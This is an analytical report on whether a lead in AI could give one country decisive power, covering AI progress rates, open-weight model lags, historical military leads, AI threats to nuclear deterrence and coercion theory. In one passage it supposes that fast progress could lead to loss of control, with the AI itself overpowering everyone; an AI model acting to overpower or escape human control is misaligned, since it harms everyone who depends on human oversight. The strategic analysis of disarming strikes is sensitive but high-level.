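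If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it arrives in three-quarters of the time that the last one took, and progress accelerates. If it takes twice as much work, doublings come at a steady pace and growth is exponential. If it takes three times as much, each doubling takes half as long again as the one before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call it a key uncertainty whether such gains shrink with each step. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.)

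MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI would greatly accelerate research in general. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add roughly another factor of three. Together, these changes have the same effect as increasing training computation more than thirtyfold every year, though the underlying estimates are rough.

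At a growth rate of thirtyfold a year, a four-month lead amounts to about three times as much effective computation, provided that none of the leader's improvements leak. A rival with three times as many chips could make up the difference. The growth is also exponential, and part of it comes from companies buying more hardware. It shows that AI is improving very quickly, but not that improvements in AI are causing further improvement.

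Experiments also limit how fast research can go. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can reason or simulate, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI research falls in between, because testing a new idea may require a long training run. If a tenth of a project's time goes on runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project at most ten times faster. Weapons development has more of this delay because prototypes are slow to test.

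### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A robot economy could also accelerate. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a theory that growth in rich countries has stayed steady because it depends on the number of researchers as well as on machines and technology, and a richer country does not automatically get more researchers. If AI did the work, a country could use its extra output to make more workers as well as more machines, and growth could speed up. The study found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back everything else.

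Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the idea to rivalry between countries. If all economies followed a curve like the one in the table and none traded with the others, the largest would eventually produce nearly all world output. With trade, the outcome depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

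Forethought thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent cannot grow eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would make the American share 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence" like the one in which industrialising countries left the others behind. It notes that some countries are clearly ahead in AI investment, performance and adoption, but calls the future impact uncertain.

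But no country makes everything it needs, and chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader might accept that loss if its economy were about to double every year, or it might withdraw from trade gradually. If the leader were a bloc, its members would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

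Even a temporary economic lead could have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could stay ahead after its rivals had caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the solar system's resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt.

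Forethought also considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. If the company acquired factories and machines worth $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, it would have to double its physical capital every month to overtake the $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought at first thought this unlikely, because it expected a doubling time of about a year, but later judged it more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

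### How rivals catch up

Forethought is least sure whether a leader could keep its technology to itself. Rivals can copy what the leader had to discover, and just knowing that something works can save them a great deal of effort. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computation spent on an answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. About four months after OpenAI released an early version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of that version's scores.

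Selling access to a model also helps rivals, who can train their own systems on its answers, a practice called distillation. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. A customer can take apart a robot or a chip to learn how it works. A spy or hacker could steal the entire result of a training run by copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels on which AI companies generally stand at two or three. Only level five would protect them against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and companies could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

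A government could restrict sales, travel and publication to keep its technology from spreading, but its own companies would lose money. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their systems' work abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. For example, an American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought therefore expects technology to spread unless a government makes a large, coordinated effort to stop it. A bloc that wants to exclude authoritarian rivals might make such an effort, or a small group that had seized power.

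A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets, a human spy could not join a team of AIs in a data centre, and it would not be hard to stop the AIs from leaking. The commenter added that the leader would be better at defending itself against hackers.

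This is a good answer to the movement of staff and to old-fashioned spying, but a weaker one to theft of the weights, because whoever copied them would get the AI research staff as well as its results. The thief would still need chips to run them. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, so a leader with far more hardware might lose its secrets and still pull ahead.

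### The lags that researchers have measured

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. An earlier Epoch analysis put the lag at three months and about seven points.

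A lag in months can be a poor guide to the gap in capability. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index in June 2026 and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

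The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) made about 110 comparisons across 17 tests. Each comparison measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score on a test. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see, probably because some developers train on public test questions or very similar ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

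Ihle and colleagues suspect that the lag is even longer on real work, but call this speculation. They may have overestimated the lag they measured, because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers, whose faults can lower the scores. Their method also counts a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. It shows how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open one, but doesn't show how long today's leaders will stay ahead.

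They found that the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The lag would grow if AI were already speeding up research at the leading companies more than elsewhere, but it would also grow if those companies simply had more chips and customers. Its growth is therefore weak evidence that AI research has begun to accelerate itself.

The open-weight lag is some evidence about competition between countries, because Ihle and colleagues got nearly the same result for the period since July 2024 when they counted only Chinese open-weight models. It is much weaker evidence about the lead of any single company. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch's index. The range of uncertainty for one model is about ten points, so a company in that position can hardly know that it is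 ahead.

These figures compare released models, not military strength, and a company could have a much better model that outsiders have never tested. The figures also don't show whether an army uses the best model available or has anything to connect it to. A country that is eight months behind on reasoning tests may have more drone factories and pilots, and its shorter fielding time could outweigh the lag.

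### Radar, atomic weapons and stealth

Past military technologies show how long leads that depend on equipment have lasted. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for a US Air Force school, compares radar, nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft on four variables: political context, scientific and industrial capacity, security (how well the leader kept its secrets), and systemic integration (fitting a technology into a strategy and an organisation that can use it).

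| Technology | Leader | How long the advantage lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain over Germany | About nine months in 1940 | Germany built its radars into an effective air-defence system |
| Atomic bomb | United States over the Soviet Union | Under five years, 1945–1949 | The Soviet Union tested its own |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States over the Soviet Union | About nine months, 1952–1953 | The Soviet Union tested its own |
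| Stealth aircraft | United States over everyone | Nearly 20 years, to 2002 | China and Russia developed ways to keep American forces at a distance |

Britain was ahead of Germany in fielding radar, although its sets were cruder than the German ones, which were smaller, more accurate and easier to move. Britain had a definite purpose, to stop bombers, and it linked its radar stations to a control system that sent up fighters only when an attack was on its way. German aircraft picked up the British signals before the war, but General Wolfgang Martini, who had sent the aircraft, could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar.

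Just after the war, the United States scored about three times as high as the Soviet Union on the index of military and industrial resources that Brow uses. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic project, expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last at least 20 years, but it lasted four. Soviet spies helped a great deal, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, told Moscow about plutonium more than two years before the bombing of Nagasaki. But the scientists at Los Alamos had warned in September 1945 that other countries could probably build a bomb within a few years, because it rested on principles already public.

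Nine months is too short an estimate of the American lead in hydrogen bombs, however. The Soviet device of 1953 had a different design and a much smaller yield, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955.

The American lead in stealth lasted longest, partly because the United States never had to use stealth against a strong opponent. The Soviet Union collapsed, and Iraq in 1990 had less than a tenth of America's score on the same index. Brow dates the end of the lead to 2002, but this is approximate because it is based on when a Washington think tank published its first public papers on methods for keeping American forces away. The Soviet Union could have built stealth aircraft but chose to spend on air defence instead. A Soviet physicist had published work on how edges scatter waves, which American intelligence translated in 1971 and Lockheed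 used in its first stealth design.

Brow thought that integration and an unstable political context mattered most. He ranked capacity lower because any serious competitor must have it, and security lower because it adds only a little time. Three cases are too few to establish a ranking, but the atomic bomb is probably the closest to AI, since two great powers treated it as urgent. None of the cases shows what happens when a lead grows by itself, as a lead in AI might, because better AI may help to design better AI.

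### Whether slightly weaker AI would be enough

A rival may be safe without catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A decisive advantage may require something like level 30 against level 15, though people who want to race to AGI seem to assume that at some level a one-level lead is enough. A rival at level 29 might have cyber defences and military planning nearly as good as the leader's, and it only needs to hold out, which may be easier than conquest.

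Ding and Dafoe judged from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Distillation, theft and sabotage would make it even harder to get 15 levels ahead.

The best reply is that the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as growth accelerates. If the leader reaches level 30 by climbing one level a month, a rival one month behind is at level 29. If the leader climbs 15 levels in that month, the rival is at level 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer this objection by arguing that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a reason for a government not to race, but the rival would still be in danger, because the AI itself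 might then be able to overpower everyone.

A better answer is fielding time, the time it takes to put a new capability into use. A leader that reaches level 30 one month before its rival has that month to field something the rival cannot withstand. It might write and launch a cyberattack in time, since software needs no factory. Missile defences or a large drone force would take longer, unless the leader had already built the factories and needed only the designs.

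## Whether a leader could disarm rivals that have nuclear weapons

A leader with the best drones and cyberweapons and the fastest factories could win every battle and still lose its cities. A rival that is losing the war can destroy much of the leader's country if some of the rival's nuclear weapons survive and it can launch them. This ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked is called second-strike capability, and it is currently the main obstacle to decisive physical capability.

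In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon concludes that neither an AI-driven economic boom nor swarms of AI-piloted drones would enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country in that position would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power, but North Korea can now deter an invasion without one.

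Nuclear states hide and spread out their weapons so that they can still strike back after an attack. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways AI might defeat these precautions. It might help an attacker destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once, cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

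### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, all in different places, and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any one of them. On average, two survive. If the fate of each warhead is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a rival has about 200 warheads, an attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, the attacker would need to cut the failure rate per warhead from one in 100 to about one in 1,900.

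In practice the warheads' fates are not independent, because many share a submarine, a base or a communications link. The table keeps the chance for each warhead at 99 per cent but varies what the warheads share.

| What the 200 warheads share | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 13% |
| Ten submarines, with 20 warheads on each | 2 | 90% |
| One command network, which the attacker either disables or fails to disable | 2 | 99% |

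A shared weakness gives the attacker a much better chance of escaping retaliation altogether, but a failed attack exposes it to far heavier retaliation. The rival still has 20 warheads if one submarine escapes, but it can launch all 200 if its command network keeps working.

The attacker can also make one mistake that affects every target. Suppose it has a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival's decoys have fooled its sensors, in which case it hits each real warhead only half the time. Its chance of destroying them all falls from 90 per cent to about 81 per cent. If the decoys have worked, about 100 warheads survive. More accurate weapons would hardly help, because the chance of destroying every warhead cannot exceed 90 per cent while the one-in-ten chance of being fooled remains.

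In all these figures, an attack succeeds only if no warhead survives. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that standard is about right, since a few warheads would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long given weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the independent case, there is about a 98 per cent chance that no more than five of the 200 warheads survive. A leader who would accept five nuclear explosions at home could therefore regard the same attack as almost certain to succeed, so whether a country has decisive physical capability depends partly on who governs it.

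### The argument that AI could erode deterrence

Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essays that superintelligent AI would use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them, according to Goldstein and Salib's summary in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025).

Govind Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI well short of superintelligence could threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent. He supposes that by the mid-2030s AI can do most of the desk work in designing and producing military hardware, and that this cuts costs roughly tenfold. To disarm a rival, the attacker must prevent it from launching while the attacking missiles are still in the air, find its submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, and intercept any missiles the rival still launches. The attacker's leaders must also overcome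 their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, so a country with cheap engineering could attempt them all together.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that a disarming strike would be most feasible as a surprise in peacetime. Silos do not move, bombers are at their airfields, and Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. That leaves only a few submarines at sea in unknown positions. However, the preparations would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces. If the rival noticed, it could send its submarines to sea and its launchers onto the roads. A country that attacked the United States might also have to disarm its allies Britain and France.

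### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by detecting faint traces that a human analyst would miss and combining them across sonar, satellites and underwater drones. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough advantage in AI could build such a surveillance system in two to four years. A new class of submarine would take five to seven years, even with AI doing most of the design work, so the rival might be exposed for some time.

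In a partial precedent, the United States could often track Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisy and at first had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

A country can also protect its existing submarines by playing recordings of submarines into the water, interfering with the attacker's sensors, or keeping its boats in seas that its navy guards. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years. The attacker also has to find every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

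Mobile launchers are easier to find because they are truck-sized objects on roads. Satellites can already pick out moving trucks, and the United States plans to launch the first of a new set of radar satellites in 2028. Pimpale considers this the part of a disarming strike most likely to work technically, but it is also the part a rival can counter most cheaply, with covered roads and dummy launchers. He estimates that a rival could deploy these in weeks or months, whereas the satellites would take at least a year or two. The attacker would therefore gain most by keeping its new surveillance secret.

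AI could help states hide weapons as well as find them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects it to improve military deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist also argues that no computer could combine all the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and the case for deterrence does not depend on that claim. If a decoy costs less to build than to rule out, the defender can keep the attacker uncertain even when the computation is possible in principle.

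### Stopping the missiles that get away

Missile defence can stop warheads that survive the initial attack. In the example of 200 independent warheads, suppose the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one and a missile shield stops 95 per cent of the survivors. Each warhead then has a one-in-2,000 chance of getting through, and the shield raises the chance that none does from 13 to 90 per cent.

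No country has a shield like that. The United States has 44 interceptors for nationwide defence, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of a hit at 55 per cent. Firing four at every warhead would stop about 96 per cent of them, but the supply would run out after 11 warheads. He thinks a country well ahead in AI could build an effective shield against a weakened second strike in three to five years. It would include about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, at a cost of roughly $20 billion. For comparison, Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

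Even Pimpale does not expect a shield to stop an intact arsenal. A rival could fire many missiles at once, add decoys, or use missiles that manoeuvre in flight. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all of them. A shield of this size would also be easy to see, so the rival would have several years to respond.

Fearon adds that a nuclear weapon does not have to arrive by missile. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Pimpale regards Poseidon as a minor threat because nobody outside Russia has verified its abilities and it can reach only coastal targets. But Fearon's argument does not depend on Poseidon, because a perfect missile shield would give every rival a strong reason to look for a way round it, and the defender would have to anticipate every method they might try.

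### Interfering with command systems

A leader might try to prevent retaliation by disrupting the systems a rival uses to detect an attack and send launch orders. AI could matter soonest here, because it is already good at finding flaws in software. The American system has more than 150 parts, many of them vulnerable to attack.

A cyberattack would leave the weapons in place, however. Fearon points out that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough to help with the rest of a strike, but it could hardly replace the rest.

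The defender can disconnect its systems from outside networks, build several that run on different software, and use its own AI to look for flaws. It can also arrange for retaliation without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system as designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale says it passed the decision to officers in a bunker.

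How long either side would need is hard to estimate. An attacker might be able to exploit a flaw within days of finding it, and a defender might repair it just as quickly. An attacker would probably need access to the rival's network well in advance, and the rival might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a war.

### Outbuilding the defender

Pimpale's case depends mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country that builds a shield will run out of money before its rival does. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, the shield becomes the better investment.

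Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much AI could save. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, their spending would fall by between half and two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing. He thinks parts could become that much cheaper, since an instrument that steers a satellite by the stars can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He is less sure about mass production, because much of the necessary knowledge is known only to factory workers and hasn't been written down for an AI to learn.

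A rival can respond by building more weapons. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025. If an attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, the chance of destroying them all is 13 per cent for 200 warheads and about 0.2 per cent for 600. Pimpale agrees that a build-up would work in the short term, but he worries that a rival with weaker AI would pay more for each new missile than the leader paid to counter it, and would eventually have to give up.

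The table sets his time estimates for an attacker with a large AI advantage beside the time its rival would need.

| Route | Time for the attacker | Countermeasure | Time for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | 2–4 years | Decoys and guarded waters, then quieter submarines | 5–7 years for new submarines |
| Finding mobile launchers | At least 1–2 years for satellites | Covered roads and dummy launchers | Weeks to months |
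| Missile defence | 3–5 years | Decoys and more warheads | About 5 years for China to nearly triple its arsenal |
| Disrupting command systems | Unclear, perhaps short | Separate networks and backup launch arrangements | Unclear, perhaps short |
| All of these through cheap mass production | 2–5 years | A larger arsenal, kept on higher alert | Immediate for higher alert, years for new weapons |

Two to five years is much longer than the leads of several months that researchers have measured in AI. A rival eight months behind would have equally good AI for hiding its weapons long before the attacker finished building. Pimpale expects the gap to widen as AI contributes to its own development. His argument depends on this, and on the rival remaining behind in the factories that turn designs into equipment.

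### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker could test every satellite, missile and interceptor separately, but it could not rehearse the attack against the real target. It would have one attempt, in which thousands of steps would have to go right within minutes or hours while the opponent tried hard to deceive it. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

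To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon meets the required success rate of 99.95 per cent, or less than one failure in 2,000 attempts, engineers would need about 6,000 independent tests without a failure. They could run these tests only against their own imitations of the enemy's submarines and decoys, so a mistake in the imitations would affect all 6,000. An attacker that wants to disrupt a command network has a similar problem. It can practise on a model, but it knows the real network only through intelligence, and a trial attack on that network might start a war.

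Simulations could still be very good, and a leader might trust them. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system was right and had detected every deception, and then risk the country's cities on that belief. Leaders may also have moral or political objections, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. But a reckless leader, or one who thought that war was coming anyway, might accept much worse odds. Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first than about a planned attack in peacetime.

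Very fast progress in AI is the hardest case for those who expect deterrence to last. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI gives one country an advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage grows faster, a rival's weapons may at times be exposed. The rival would have some warning if the leader built new satellites or missile shields, but none if the leader developed a program that found launchers in pictures it was already collecting. The leader could have such a program within days, but it would still have only its existing sensors and weapons, and its commanders would need time to test the program and plan around it.

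Fearon and Pimpale both think that a disarming strike is infeasible today and that new technology would set off a contest between measures and countermeasures, but they disagree about who would win it. Fearon expects the defender to keep up, because it only has to preserve the possibility of terrible retaliation. Pimpale expects the side with better AI to improve its weapons faster than the other can respond. On the evidence so far, Fearon has the stronger case for the next few years, because the attacker has to succeed at everything, while many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. Pimpale's case would become much stronger if one country gained a lead of several years and could also manufacture at the speed and cost he imagines.

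### What follows if deterrence holds, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race to AGI. If deterrence holds, the winner will not rule the world, but it could still do very well in wars where its rivals would not risk their own cities. A nuclear power that lost the race could still defend itself at home but would lose much of its influence abroad. If China were far ahead, for example, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

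If deterrence fails, the leader might become the only country able to use nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. Goldstein and Salib think it could then demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. Its rivals would see the danger coming and might take desperate measures, such as letting more officers order a launch or building systems that fire unless somebody regularly tells them not to. A country might even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping the effects on the climate would deter an attacker whose shield could stop every missile.

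Each of these measures makes an accidental war more likely, and governments might adopt them even if a disarming strike was impossible. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike may plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack. Detection systems have raised false alarms before, as in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile launch. Kimball reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. A threatened country might also attack the leader's AI industry while it still could.

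### What mature nanotechnology would change

Pimpale's estimates assume satellites and interceptors built in ordinary factories over several years. Mature nanotechnology, with its self-copying factories, would produce more equipment, faster. For example, one-kilogram sensors placed in every square kilometre of ocean would weigh about 360,000 tonnes in total. A one-kilogram factory that doubled daily would reach that mass in about 29 days, if it had enough energy and materials. A rival without such factories would still need years to build a new submarine.

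The cost-exchange ratio would also move sharply in the leader's favour. A country that could make interceptors and drones for little more than the cost of raw materials might build enough to outnumber all the missiles and decoys its rival could afford. But a rival with similar factories could deploy decoys at sea just as quickly, and the leader would lose much of this advantage.

The sensors would still have to send signals through seawater, a submarine commander could still choose a course at random, and the leader would have only one attempt. Within days and without building new weapons, its rival could raise its alert level or give more officers the power to launch.

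One could answer each of these points by imagining a still better machine. Fearon compares such arguments about AI to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If a leader is assumed to have any ability that the laws of physics allow, no defence can be good enough. Nobody has tested Gubrud's view that nuclear arsenals would deter an attack until the new machines were very refined. No nanofactory exists, so nobody has measured how well its products could find a submarine, stop a missile or see through a decoy.

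## What the power to destroy can make others do

A leader that had disarmed its rivals could destroy almost anything it chose at little risk to itself. The third of the four claims is that it could use that ability to make people obey, which it would have to do to govern anyone. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out in the 1960s what a threat of violence can achieve. The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, offer a partial test.

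### Force, threats and promises

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength, whatever the opponent wants. With enough of it, a country can seize a port, disarm a garrison or lock people up. Coercion uses the power to hurt, and it works only if the victim chooses to give in. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a fighter can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a hold that hurts until he starts walking.

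Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A leader could wreck a rival's data centres without its government's consent, but it could not use brute force to get the rival's engineers to design chips, because the engineers would have to do the work.

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, also divided coercion into deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, and compellence, which makes someone act. A country can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to start something unpleasant and continue until the other side acts. It also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. An order to "go back" is less clear than "stay where you are" because it leaves open how far. A government that gives in to a compellent threat visibly submits, while one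 that is deterred can say it never meant to attack.

The order "do not build this" is deterrence when it is given to a country with no AI programme. A rival that is already building would have to stop, by some date and to some degree that the leader could check, so giving it the same order has most of the difficulties of compellence.

Every threat also needs a promise. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will save him. Suppose a target expects harm H from an attack. It puts the chance of an attack at q if it refuses and at r if it complies, and the concession itself would cost it C. Complying is the better choice only if:

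C < (q − r) × H

Suppose the target would lose 20 by conceding and 100 if attacked. If it puts q at 50 per cent and r at 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 40, and it should give in. If it raises its estimate of r to 40 per cent, the right-hand side falls to 10 and it should refuse, although the leader is as strong as before. More destructive weapons raise H, but they do not help if the target expects an attack either way, and they may lower q if nobody believes the leader would use them.

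Schelling remarked that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble with promises. The problem is worst when the demand is for disarmament, because a country that hands over its weapons is less able to resist the next demand. The formula also leaves out pride, and some governments would rather fight than be seen to submit.

Schelling regarded the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as coercion and wrote that its political target was the survivors in Tokyo. Japan surrendered within days, but the Soviet Union had entered the war against it that same week, and historians still argue over whether the bombs or the Soviet entry mattered more. Japan had also lost most of its navy and could no longer defend its cities against air attack, so its conventional defeat was nearly complete when the bombs fell.

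### How many bombs the United States had

After Japan's surrender, the American arsenal was much smaller than most people imagined. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives annual figures that are higher than the government's own, which were secret for decades. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) reports that the government first released its count in 1993, for the years 1946 to 1961.

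| Year | Bombs, Gartner's figures | Bombs, official figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | not in the 1993 release |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |

The arsenal was weaker than even these numbers suggest. In April 1947 it probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled, and a trained team needed about two days to put one together. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could deliver them, and the Air Force had a few dozen. Each plane carried a single bomb and could reach most Soviet targets only from bases overseas. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved designs that got more explosive power from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

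Few Americans knew any of this. In a 1949 speech, Brien McMahon, the senator who had written most of the Atomic Energy Act, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" (reprinted in part in FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Secrecy may have made the arsenal look bigger than it was. But Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence American production figures, so Stalin may have had a better idea of its size than most senators did.

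### What Washington wanted and what it got

The United States wanted the free elections in Eastern Europe that Stalin had promised at the Yalta conference. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the atomic bomb would strengthen his bargaining position. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, made jokes about it, and the meeting broke up without agreement. The United States never told the Soviet Union to leave or face atomic attack, and over the next three years Communist parties took control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in February 1948 of Czechoslovakia.

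The United States had more success in Iran. Soviet troops stayed in the north of the country past the agreed date, then left in May 1946 after American protests and a complaint at the United Nations. President Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no evidence of one. Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later refused to ratify.

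With the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the United States tried to turn its atomic monopoly into a permanent settlement. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a chronology by the historian Alex Wellerstein, notes that the United States would keep its "still tiny" stockpile for the time being. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on the plan that December, and the plan went no further.

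Each government's plan asked the other to rely on promises. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have had the Soviet Union open its laboratories and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan called for the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A threat might have made refusing the Baruch Plan more dangerous, but it would have given Moscow no more reason to trust the United States.

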